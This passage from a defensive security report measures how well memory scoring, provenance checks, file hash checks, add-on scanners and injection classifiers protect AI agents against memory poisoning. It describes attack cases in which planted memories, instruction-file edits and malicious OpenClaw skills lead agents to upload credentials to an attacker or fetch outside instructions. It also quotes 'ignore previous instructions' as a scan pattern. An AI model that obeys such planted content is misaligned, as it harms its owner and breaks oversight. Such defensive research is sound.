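| (e) "run tests before committing" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (f) add-on's standing rule | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
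| Known supplier's new bank details, genuine | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Known supplier's new bank details, forged | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60 |

The phrase rules could not catch (d), which contains no suspicious wording, but the score gives it 50 points because the contact is new and the subject is payments. A threshold of 50 would flag both (b) and (d). It would also flag a user who switches from English to French, and it would miss (f), which scores the same as the user's first request for French. Lowering the threshold to 30 would catch (f) but also flag that request.

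The genuine and forged bank details get the same score because the four signals measure change and importance, and both messages announce the same important change. If each message also introduced a new contact person, both would score 90. Source reputation may not help, since a real supplier and an impostor can both write from outside the company. A false alarm adds little work here, though, because a careful company would ring the supplier before paying into a new account anyway. Asking a user to confirm that they want French is harder to justify.

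The phrase signal also depends on when the engine computes it. In Faizan's worked example, a web page tells the agent to "remember" a travel company as the official emergency booking provider. The extracted memory states only that the company is the official provider, so the phrase is gone before the engine scores the entry. The sample entry's score of 70 matches the points for a new vendor plus a contradiction. It includes no points for the phrase and apparently none for vendor information, although that is on the list of sensitive subjects. To use the phrase signal, an engine would have to score the source text alongside the extracted memory.

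Faizan also provides a short demonstration program, which uses a different score. It adds 25 points for each of five signals, including words such as "official", words such as "provider", anything that looks like a domain name, and the lack of a user's confirmation. It refuses to use a memory that scores 50 or more. The program saves every memory and scores it only when the agent retrieves it, so it demonstrates read-time screening. Its pattern for domain names matches any run of letters and digits followed by a dot and at least two more letters, which includes file names such as `package.json`. An unconfirmed note that "this repository uses pnpm" scores 25 and passes, but adding "according to package.json" raises the score to 50, and the note is rejected. Faizan presents the code as a proof of concept, so it isn't a fair test of the proposal, but it shows that a rule that looks sensible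 for travel bookings can wrongly reject programming notes.

Faizan reports no detection rate or false-positive rate for either score. The points appear to be judgements about how serious each signal is, and a company would have to test them on its own memory writes before choosing a threshold. TechRadar objects more generally that scoring makes poisoning harder but does not change how the agent treats an entry that gets through.

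### What a contradiction can show

Contradiction is the most useful of Forcepoint's signals against false facts, because checking for it means comparing the new text with memories already stored. A filter that reads only the new text can't detect that "15 playlists" is wrong, but the store may already hold the true number. A contradiction check might therefore have caught some of Karunanidhi's 360 false memories, if it had matched them to stored entries about the same things.

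But in a store that works well, many contradictions will be corrections that the user wants. Facts change, as when the office moves from York to Leeds, and an agent has to update its memory to match. LongMemEval, the benchmark behind Karunanidhi's experiment, tests this in 78 of its 500 questions.

The signal also favours whichever statement arrives first. If (d) is the first payments contact the agent receives, it contradicts nothing, and the genuine contact will raise the alarm when it arrives. Faizan's design sensibly holds the new memory until the user confirms it, and keeps the old entry in use in the meantime. The user may know which contact is right, or can at least look it up. Holding memories this way works well for bank details but badly for anything that changes every day.

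### Who supplied the text

The phrase signal adds 30 points to the entry in (a), although the user typed an ordinary request. Checking where the entry came from would avoid that penalty. trackr.live's *Agent Memory Poisoning Survives the Session* estimates the benefit using an imaginary platform with 4,000 daily users, each causing six to twelve memory writes a day. If 10 to 15% of those writes contain phrases such as "always" or "from now on", a phrase rule raises between 2,400 and 7,200 alarms a day, mostly on preferences users want kept. Limiting the rule to text from tool results and retrieved documents should leave few enough alarms for a person to read. The figures are illustrative, but the reasoning applies wherever users type most of the standing preferences themselves.

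This works only if the developer records where each memory came from. According to trackr.live, Mem0 and Letta can store a source label with an entry but do not determine on their own whether a fact came from a tool or from the user, at least in their 2025 releases. A label can also name the wrong source. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack in which an assistant reads hidden instructions in a shared document but does not act on them. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant changes its memory. A label that records only the latest message would attribute the change to the user, even though the document caused it.

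Even with accurate labels, a rule that treats all tool results as untrusted would block much of what makes memory useful. trackr.live gives the same example as (c) and suggests checking for a low-trust source combined with text meant to direct the agent's future behaviour. Under that rule, (a) and (e) pass because the user typed them, and (c) passes because it is a statement of fact. Assuming the rule also covers edits to instruction files, it flags (b) and (f) and misses only (d), which is the best result so far on the six cases.

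A contributors' guide might tell everyone to run the code formatter before each commit. That instruction reaches the agent through a file, but the user may want the agent to remember it. trackr.live expects some false alarms of this kind to remain, and argues that reliably distinguishing an instruction about future behaviour from an ordinary fact requires a language model.

One of Microsoft's design principles is to establish the user's intent as well as provenance before storing anything. Microsoft 365 Copilot runs a check called Task Adherence on every explicit memory write, which compares the write with what the user asked for. This could separate (a) from (b) even if the two requests had identical wording, because the user wanted only one of them. It is less clear how the check would help with inferred writes such as (c) and (d), which the user never requested. Microsoft gives no error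 rates for the check.

### What distrust costs at retrieval

A system can also store everything with a label and use the provenance later, when it ranks memories for a new request. Karunanidhi's experiment measured the cost of this in lost facts. Leaving aside some smaller terms, Aegis ranks each memory by a weighted sum:

score = w_s × similarity + w_t × trust

Similarity is how close the memory is to the question, and trust is 0 for an untrusted channel and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted memory outranks one of the user's own if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 × w_t / w_s, where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity. With the weights that Aegis shipped with (w_s = 0.60 and w_t = 0.15), that threshold was 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions and had a lead of 0.32, so the weighting barely changed accuracy, which was 0.317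 with it and 0.300 without it.

Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which increased the necessary lead to 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 0.475. In a second version of the test, where most of the untrusted material was harmless, the same weights raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. Some of that gain may have come from removing distractions, because all of the harmless untrusted material was irrelevant to the questions.

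A third version contained no attack, but Karunanidhi marked the conversations that held the answers as untrusted, as if the agent had learned them from web pages or tools. Trust weighting reduced accuracy from 0.858 to 0.042, because the system did not retrieve a memory containing the answer to any of the 120 questions. It mostly replied that it did not know, which is safer than confidently giving a false answer but of little use to someone who asks, for example, which package manager a project uses.

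This was a deliberate worst case, and Karunanidhi estimates that a system in which a tenth of the evidence comes from untrusted sources would lose about a tenth of its answerable questions. Karunanidhi proposes replacing the penalty with a limit on how much of the retrieved text may come from untrusted sources, so that useful facts from tools could still reach the agent but planted ones could not fill its context. Nobody has tested this yet, and a single false payments contact would fit within almost any limit.

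## Watching the files that hold an agent's instructions

Ranking memories by trust works only where the system retrieves them one at a time. An agent loads an instruction file into its context whole, so a defender has to watch the file itself. OpenClaw, one of the two agents that Dash and colleagues attacked, is a good example because it can edit almost everything that defines it. This open-source personal agent runs on its owner's computer with full system access, takes requests through chat apps such as Telegram, and keeps its state in ordinary text files.

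Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, sort these files into three groups:

| Group | Files | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md, AGENTS.md | the agent's persona and values, a profile of the owner, rules of operation |
| Knowledge | MEMORY.md | facts, the owner's preferences, habits |
| Capability | the skills folder | add-ons, called skills, each with instructions in a SKILL.md file and sometimes scripts |

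A further file, HEARTBEAT.md, lists tasks that the agent carries out at regular intervals. By Wang and colleagues' account, OpenClaw loads its persistent files at the start of every session, and the agent rewrites them as it learns. (In Dash and colleagues' tests the agent had to search for its memories, so the amount it loads may depend on the setup.)

Text in these files influences an agent more than the same kind of text in a conversation. Wang and colleagues measured this on a live OpenClaw instance connected to Gmail and a test account at the payments company Stripe, using four models current in early 2026. They planted content that made a harmful action look routine, then asked the agent to take that action. When the content was in MEMORY.md, the agent carried out the action in 90.8% of runs, averaged over the four models. The average was 80.4% for the identity files and 70.0% when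 the content appeared only earlier in the same conversation. With nothing planted, it was 24.6%.

Planting something in the identity files worked slightly less well than planting it in MEMORY.md, but edits to the identity files are harder to check. In one scenario, USER.md listed an attacker's web address as the owner's backup location, and the agent uploaded login credentials there when asked to sync them to "my backup location". The agent still treated the credentials as sensitive but assumed the destination was approved. An auditor can check a made-up refund habit in MEMORY.md against the payment records, but only the owner knows whether a backup location is genuine.

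### Add-ons that edited the files

OpenClaw users share skills through a public registry called ClawHub, and some of those skills edit the agent's files. *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026), from the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes two, including devinism, which presents itself as "the first AI religion" and a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents. Users who follow its instructions download and run a script that adds "reminders" to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. Those lines may remain after the user deletes the skill's folder, and antivirus programs have little to detect because no suspicious process needs to keep running.

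The other skill, wake-up, installs a HEARTBEAT.md file that has the agent contact an outside server every four hours for new instructions. It also urges agents to recommend the skill to others. VirusTotal thinks the skill is probably an art project or a social experiment. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, lists what appears to be the same skill among 49 likely malicious ones, because the skill puts attacker-controlled content into the agent's memory.

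Ordinary criminals seem to target these files too. The security company Snyk (2026) confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills and advises people who have installed skills to check SOUL.md and MEMORY.md for changes. In an article on a late January 2026 campaign that used 335 skills to deliver malware, Snyk reports that the attackers also targeted those two files.

Terra Security reported to OpenClaw's developers that remote content could end up as trusted text in a workspace file, but the developers did not accept this as a violation of a trust boundary. Owners who disagree have to add their own protection.

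### Comparing a file with its approved version

A hash check is the simplest protection. According to skills.sh's *soul-guardian* listing, the owner of an agent first has the tool record a baseline, which is the SHA-256 hash of each file in its approved state. Later checks compute the hashes again. If one differs, the tool saves a line-by-line comparison of the old and new text, and its next step depends on the file:

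- It restores SOUL.md and AGENTS.md to the approved version and alerts the owner.
- It only sends an alert for USER.md, IDENTITY.md, TOOLS.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md.
- It ignores the separate notes in the memory folder.

The user's rule about running tests in (e) and the add-on's rule in (f) are both added to AGENTS.md. Both edits change the hash, so the tool sends the same kind of alert and removes both lines. To keep the rule about tests, the user has to run an approval command before the next check. ClawHub warns in its review of the tool that an intentional edit nobody has approved "can be overwritten". The tool also cannot prove who made a change, according to its documentation.

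On the files it watches, a hash check therefore has detection and false-positive rates of 100%, so its precision depends only on how often legitimate edits occur. Suppose an attacker edits a file once a year. If the owner and the agent make ten legitimate edits a month, one alarm in 121 is real. If they make two a year, one in three is real, which most owners would probably tolerate. Hash checks suit SOUL.md much better than MEMORY.md because it is edited less often.

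A second tool, described in ClawVitals' *Agent Config Tamper Detection*, takes the same logic further. Its hash check covers SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, AGENTS.md and USER.md, but by default leaves out MEMORY.md, TOOLS.md and HEARTBEAT.md because they change often. That avoids most false alarms, but HEARTBEAT.md is the file that wake-up installs, and a false payments contact such as (d) would most likely go into MEMORY.md.

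The baseline can be wrong. If devinism had already added its reminders when the owner recorded the baseline, the tool would protect them. If automatic restoring was on, the tool would also put the reminders back after the owner deleted them, unless the owner also approved the deletion.

The recommended setup of soul-guardian has two further problems. First, the owner records the baseline and then adds an instruction to HEARTBEAT.md, a watched file, telling the agent to run the check regularly and pass on any alert. The first alert should therefore be a false one, caused by the tool's own installation. Second, the setup relies on the agent to report tampering with its own instructions. A separate mode avoids the second problem by checking the files every 30 seconds without the agent's help.

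### Reading the files for signs of tampering

ClawVitals also scans the text of the files for invisible characters that can hide instructions in ordinary-looking text, phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and links to websites where people host scripts. This scan needs no baseline, so it can find a planted line that was there before the owner installed the tool. It raises no alarm on (e), but it misses (f) unless the add-on's rule contains one of the patterns.

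Each pattern has innocent uses. Persian spelling uses an invisible character, and so do many emoji. A cautious owner might add a line to AGENTS.md that quotes "ignore previous instructions" as an example of what to disregard, and the phrase rules for memory entries would also flag that line by mistake.

Text that asks for changes to the agent's own files is a more specific signal. VirusTotal advises people to treat any skill that asks them to edit SOUL.md or AGENTS.md as a request for permanent access to the agent. That advice would have caught devinism and would catch (f). But soul-guardian also asks users to edit HEARTBEAT.md, and it overwrites SOUL.md. ClawHub's review lists this as a finding, although restoring the file is the tool's purpose. A scanner that looks for self-editing will therefore flag both the attack and the protection against it, and the owner has to decide which to allow.

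### How often scanners for add-ons are wrong

Scanning a skill before anybody installs it could stop (f) before it touches a file. ClawHub runs several scanners on its skills, and three groups of researchers have examined how well such scanners work. Only Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared them with human judgement on a sizeable sample. They drew 180 skills from the 276 whose files they could match exactly to the version the scanners had seen. Two people with experience in software security labelled each skill without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, even if it wasn't malicious.

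The results in the table are weighted to represent all 276 skills. Static analysis here means matching patterns in text and code without running anything. Based on the published rates, about 39% of the skills deserved a flag. The last column recalculates precision for a registry where only 2% deserve one, assuming the other rates stay the same.

| Scanner | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision, 276 skills | Precision at a 2% base rate |
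|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 18.7% | 67.4% | 6% |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 4.6% | 74.8% | 9% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 50.7% | 3% |

The 2% is close to the 1.9% of skills that two audits found to be malicious (76 of 3,984 in Snyk's and 49 of 2,556 in *ClawdPwned*). The scanners may well be better at finding outright malware than at finding everything a careful reviewer would question, so the last column is only a rough guide. A clean result is not very reassuring either, because the reviewers flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged.

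The scanners also disagree with each other. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of three scanners for 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, and all three flagged 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had an alarm from only one scanner. The scanners disagree mainly because they look for different things. VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from antivirus engines, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the registry had judged malicious. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged only 14 of them, and it raised a warning on 32.7% of the skills that the registry had judged clean.

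That last figure isn't quite a false-positive rate, because Koc and colleagues intend SkillSpector's warnings as advice about risk, such as that a skill for syncing health data handles sensitive information. The registry's verdicts also come from a language model, and nobody has checked them systematically. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, so they have some interest in explaining disagreement as a division of labour. The data partly support that explanation, since a scanner that reads instructions can't be expected to recognise a known virus in a bundled program.

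But for an owner who treats every warning as a reason not to install something, these warnings are false alarms, whatever their purpose. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a scan of a library of 163 skills for research agents that produced 34 critical findings. Of these, 28 came from three rules that fire when a package both reads an environment variable and makes a network call. Password-stealing malware does both, but so does any skill that reads its own access key and logs in to its service. The library's developers call the pattern a systematic false positive.

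Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, tried to reduce such alarms by looking at the software project around a skill. They first ran five scanners on 27,111 skills from another marketplace, skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills, but only one scanner flagged 6,032 of those, and all five flagged just 33. For 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, they then had a language model compare the skill with the documentation and code in its repository. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

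The share of false alarms may be below 99.48%. In the 15 cases, the skill fitted its repository and the repository looked suspicious, so a hostile skill slipped into an honest project would apparently not count. Two reviewers manually checked 18 repositories and judged them harmless, but by the formula for zero observed cases in the first section, up to about 15% of the repositories could still be malicious. Still, the method costs only about one US cent per skill and uses information that most scanners ignore.

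Snyk reports much better figures for its own scanner. Its detectors for critical problems caught 90 to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. By the same formula, the false-positive rate could be as high as 2.95%, which at a base rate of 2% would put precision as low as about 38%. Snyk also says it tuned the detectors to avoid false alarms on widely used legitimate skills, the same kind it tested them on. Because automated scanning came before the human review, malicious skills that the scanner missed may never have entered the test.

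None of these rates is specific to skills that write to instruction files. SkillSpector has a category for memory poisoning, but it is not among the ten most common categories in Koc and colleagues' data, and the smallest of those ten covers 511 skills. A scanner could get much better at finding (f) without its overall score visibly changing.

### Read-only files and approval

Since a scanner can miss a bad add-on, VirusTotal recommends protecting instruction files like the keys to a server, keeping them "immutable by default, monitored for changes, and reviewed like code". If the operating system makes AGENTS.md read-only, it blocks the edits in both (e) and (f) until someone unlocks the file. This works against both scripts and the agent, as long as neither can remove the restriction. An agent with full access to the system may be able to, so the file should belong to an account the agent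 doesn't control.

Wang and colleagues tested a softer version, in which they instructed the agent to protect its own files. In a passage added to AGENTS.md, they told the agent to show the owner any change that could affect future sessions and wait for approval before writing it. They also asked it to take special care with email addresses, web addresses and actions it would later carry out automatically.

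They then sent the agent 38 prompts that tried to plant content, 12 in MEMORY.md and 26 in the identity files, and a matched set of legitimate requests, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details. They ran the tests five times and compared the files before and after each prompt to see whether the agent had made the edit. The table shows the share of requested edits that ended up in the files.

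| Model | Attacks, no protection | Attacks, protected | Legitimate, no protection | Legitimate, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Average | 87.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 6.2% |

With the instruction in place, the agents held back 95.0% of the attacks and 93.8% of the legitimate updates. The claim in the paper's abstract that file protection blocks 97% of attacks seems to come from the best single result, GPT-5.4's fall from 97.4% to zero. If 1% of all edits were attacks, about 1% of the held edits would be too, so the owner learns almost nothing from a request for approval about whether an edit is dangerous. For Sonnet 4.5, a held edit was slightly less likely to be an attack than an edit picked at random.

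Wang and colleagues conclude that current models can't reliably tell malicious edits from legitimate ones, but the results without protection suggest that they can do so a little. Opus 4.6 refused 31.6% of the attacks and none of the legitimate updates, though with so few prompts its true false-positive rate could still be several per cent. The protection instruction replaced this selective refusal with a request to hold nearly every edit, and the agents mostly complied, so the results with protection reflect obedience more than judgement.

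The test's design also made it hard for the models to do better. According to the paper, a test program delivered the prompts through Telegram, the owner's own channel, so an attack and a legitimate request seemed to come from the same person. The agent could judge a request only by its wording and plausibility. A system that recorded where each request came from could at least treat (f) differently from (e).

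"Blocked" also overstates what happened to the legitimate updates, because the instruction tells the agent to propose the change and wait, and the test apparently ended without anybody answering. Wang and colleagues write that file protection effectively freezes the agent's ability to learn, but that would be true only if the owner never replied. An owner who did reply would have one more message to answer for each update, and that burden grows quickly. The word overstates what happened to the attacks too, since nobody measured how many of the proposed malicious edits a busy owner would have approved.

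The instruction has no effect on a script that writes to the files directly, as devinism's installer does. The instruction is also in AGENTS.md, one of the files it is supposed to protect.

Wang and colleagues also tried a defence that checks the agent's actions and leaves the files alone. On Sonnet 4.5, a skill with a checklist to follow before any consequential action reduced harmful actions from 85.4% to 9.2% after an attack on the identity files, and from 89.2% to 17.5% after an attack on the agent's knowledge. When the owner installed the skill but did not load it at the start of the session, the rates fell only to 76.2% and 71.7%. They did not test the checklist on legitimate tasks, and they counted every request for confirmation as a success, so how often it raises false alarms is unknown.

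Coding agents face the same kind of attack. Wang and colleagues cite two demonstrations from 2025 that used the rule files of Cursor and Copilot. Teams that keep such files in version control already have something like a hash baseline and a record of who made each change, and they can require a colleague to approve changes. The record helps less when the agent makes the change, because agents often commit under the user's name, so (e) and (f) both appear to be the user's work.

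The table below shows how the three kinds of protection apply to the six example writes, assuming the agent obeys the approval instruction and stores (a) to (d) in MEMORY.md and (e) and (f) in AGENTS.md.

| Case | Hash check (soul-guardian's defaults) | Text scan (ClawVitals' patterns) | Approval instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) user asks for answers in French | false alarm | no alarm | held, false alarm |
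| (b) web page asks for trust | flagged, correctly | missed | held, correctly |
| (c) "this repository uses pnpm" | false alarm | no alarm | probably held, false alarm |
| (d) false payments contact | flagged, correctly | missed | held, correctly |
| (e) "run tests before committing" | false alarm, edit undone | no alarm | held, false alarm |
| (f) add-on's standing rule | flagged and undone, correctly | missed, unless the rule contains a pattern | held, unless a script writes it |

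With ClawVitals' defaults, the hash check would cover only (e) and (f). An owner could usually tell them apart by reading the changed lines, since they know which rule they asked for. That is harder with (d), where the changed line is a plausible name and address that the owner may never have seen.

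## Trained classifiers and harmless text that contains trigger words

A classifier learns from examples what attacks look like, so it can flag phrasings that a hand-written rule would miss because nobody thought of them in advance. Unlike a hash check, it doesn't flag every edit. Most available classifiers are built to detect prompt injections in general, and developers usually place them between an agent's tools and its context.

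### From labelled examples to a threshold

In *InjecGuard* (2024), Li and Liu published both their classifier and its training data. They collected 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 prompt injections, mostly from 20 public datasets, and trained DeBERTa, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write any, to tell the two apart. It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1 in about 15 milliseconds. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta built the first version of its classifier, Prompt Guard, in much the same way, from a multilingual DeBERTa with 86 million parameters.

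The classifier raises an alarm when a text's score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5 by default. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It starts where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing (0% on both rates) and ends where it is so low that the classifier flags everything (100% on both). Guessing produces a straight line between those points. A good classifier's curve rises steeply at the start because the classifier can catch most attacks at thresholds that produce few false alarms.

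The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which a later section covers. Researchers often compare classifiers at a false-positive rate of 1%, because an agent reads far more harmless text than attacks.

The curve also depends on the test data. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports that in Meta's tests, the first Prompt Guard caught 97.5% of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to break its safety rules) with a false-positive rate of 3.9%. It caught 71.4% of injections embedded in other text, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

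### How a classifier learns to distrust "ignore"

If "ignore" is common in the attack examples and rare in the harmless ones, a classifier can do well in training by treating the word as evidence of an attack. Li and Liu give the example "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" ProtectAI v2, a widely used open classifier, labelled this question an injection and gave extremely high weight to the word "ignore".

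They built a test set called NotInject to measure this bias, in three steps:

1. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless texts, and looked for words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A word in 50th place among the attacks and 2,000th among the harmless texts, for example, would be a strong candidate.
2. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words that had nothing to do with attacks.
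3. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences around the remaining trigger words, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. People then checked that the sentences were safe.

All 339 sentences are harmless, so every alarm is false. Li and Liu report the share of sentences that each model passed, which the table converts into false-positive rates. The table also shows results on ordinary harmless text and on attacks from two other benchmarks.

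| Model | Flagged, harmless with trigger words | Flagged, ordinary harmless text | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

Li and Liu describe ProtectAI v2's result on NotInject as close to random guessing. That comparison is a little misleading, because a classifier that flagged nothing would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3, a general filter for malicious content, gets a nearly perfect score but misses most of the attacks. A NotInject score therefore means little without a detection rate.

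The first Prompt Guard looks far worse here than in Meta's own tests. *PromptShield* (2025) partly explains why. The model has separate labels for jailbreaks and injections, and it gave the injection label even to "hello!". Prompt Guard's developers told PromptShield's researchers that the jailbreak label was closer to the usual meaning of prompt injection. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, counted either label as a flag, yet the model flagged only 5.8% of a sample of emails, web pages and software documentation. The injection label probably works better on documents, where text that addresses an assistant is suspicious, than on messages people type to an assistant. This matters for memory because a request such as (a), to answer in French from now on, also addresses the assistant.

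### Retraining against the bias

To find which words their own classifier was biased against, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or part of a word), one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any alarm indicated a bias. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the tokens that had raised alarms, and retrained the classifier from scratch with those sentences added to its training data.

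Adding 435 examples in formats such as CSV and log files had earlier raised the detection rate from 70.2% to 76.0%, but also raised the false-positive rate on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%. After retraining, the detection rate was 77.4% and the false-positive rate was 12.7%.

The second figure probably overstates InjecGuard's performance. Li and Liu did not train it on NotInject, but they generated the new training sentences with the same language model used for NotInject, and apparently with the same prompt. As in the test, each sentence was written around one, two or three suspicious words. InjecGuard flags ordinary harmless text slightly more often than NotInject sentences, so trigger words no longer explain most of its false alarms.

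Li and Liu's classifier is now better known as PIGuard. Liu found that InjecGuard and PIGuard gave identical scores on every input.

More recent models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several general safety classifiers and found that false alarms mostly increased with the number of trigger words, from 1.77% to 10.62% for Granite and from zero to 3.54% for Qwen3Guard. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, raised none, which puts the upper limit on its false-positive rate for such sentences at about 0.9%. But like Llama Guard 3, these models detect unsafe content in general, so a low false-positive rate doesn't show that they would catch an injection. The screening pipeline in Aegis caught 83.2% of indirect injections and flagged 1.5% of harmless text full of trigger words. According to Karunanidhi, that false-positive rate is about a tenth of the rate for the DeBERTa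 classifiers in the same comparison.

### False alarms that stop an agent's work

A false alarm can end an agent's task. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this with 97 simulated office, travel and banking tasks, such as paying a bill. Without any attacks, GPT-4o completed 69.0% of them. When a ProtectAI classifier screened every tool result and aborted the agent at the first alarm, the success rate fell to 41.5%, again without attacks. False alarms therefore stopped the agent from completing about 40% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. *The Price of Safety* also cites the 41.5% figure as a rare measurement of how a defence affects performance when there is no attack.

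That result is from 2024, and newer detectors do much better. Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (2025) reports an AgentDojo test of Llama Prompt Guard 2, the successor to the first Prompt Guard. The larger of its two versions, with 86 million parameters, reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, while task success fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. The starting rates differ from the 2024 test's, so only the size of the drop is comparable.

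Liu tested both versions of Prompt Guard 2 and 13 other classifiers. To get tool results that were certain to be harmless, Liu replayed the reference solutions to AgentDojo's tasks, with no attack and no language model. This gave 339 outputs (coincidentally the same as the number of sentences in NotInject). The same method gave 1,533 outputs from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu then planted attacks in the data, reran the same tool calls, and counted any output that changed as an attack.

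The table's first two columns show false alarms at each classifier's default threshold. A task counts as stopped if the classifier flags any of the task's outputs. The last three columns show the detection rate with the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate on each column's benchmark. BIPIA is an older benchmark of attacks in emails, tables and code.

| Classifier | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
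|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M (2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
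| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

On both agent benchmarks, the best newer classifiers catch most of the planted instructions and stop few or no ordinary tasks. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on the 1,872 harmless outputs. If those outputs were independent, its false-positive rate would be below about 0.2%, but they come from only two simulators and many share a format. The detection rates are also upper bounds, as Liu points out, because the attacks were standard templates that nobody had adapted to the classifier.

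Liu reports that ProtectAI v2 stopped 69.1% of tasks, which is higher than the loss in AgentDojo's own test. One possible reason is that GPT-4o did not always make the same tool calls as the reference solutions.

PIGuard gave its top score, 1.00, to an output that only confirmed a password update. Classifiers can apparently become biased against formatting, such as brackets and labels, as well as words, and this seems to cause many of PIGuard's false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and detection hardly changed.

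In the AgentDojo test with attacks, raising PIGuard's threshold made its alarms less reliable because some of its highest scores went to harmless outputs. At its default threshold, it caught about 73% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 20.0%. If 1% of outputs contained attacks, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. With the threshold raised until the false-positive rate was 1%, it caught only 2.1% of attacks, and about 2% of its alarms would be real. At the same false-positive rate, about 41% of alarms would be real for the larger Prompt Guard 2 and about 45% for Horizon-Labs.

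### Scores on unfamiliar data

PIGuard ranks first on BIPIA but thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. Across all the classifiers, Liu found no relationship between the two rankings. The correlation was 0.01, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

PIGuard does well on BIPIA because its training data includes 1,116 labelled inputs from that benchmark. Liu tested it only on attack strings it had not seen, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of email and table as the training examples. The 77.4% detection rate in Li and Liu's own comparison also looks less impressive, since some of those test attacks came from BIPIA.

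PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks are not many, but training on an attack's wording gave no visible advantage when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs, the best classifier on both agent benchmarks, was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the parts of its training data that contained such examples.

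Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested the problem more generally with 18 datasets and about 105,000 texts. The classifiers were simple models that read the internal activations of a larger language model. Fomin measured their performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random attack gets a higher score than a random harmless text. For the main model, the area was 0.996 when the test and training texts came from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested on a dataset left out of training. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

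Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a classifier can get many answers right by recognising the dataset. Fomin trained a separate model to name the dataset a text came from, and it was correct 96.6% of the time. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that a random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was competitive on familiar data using only single words as input.

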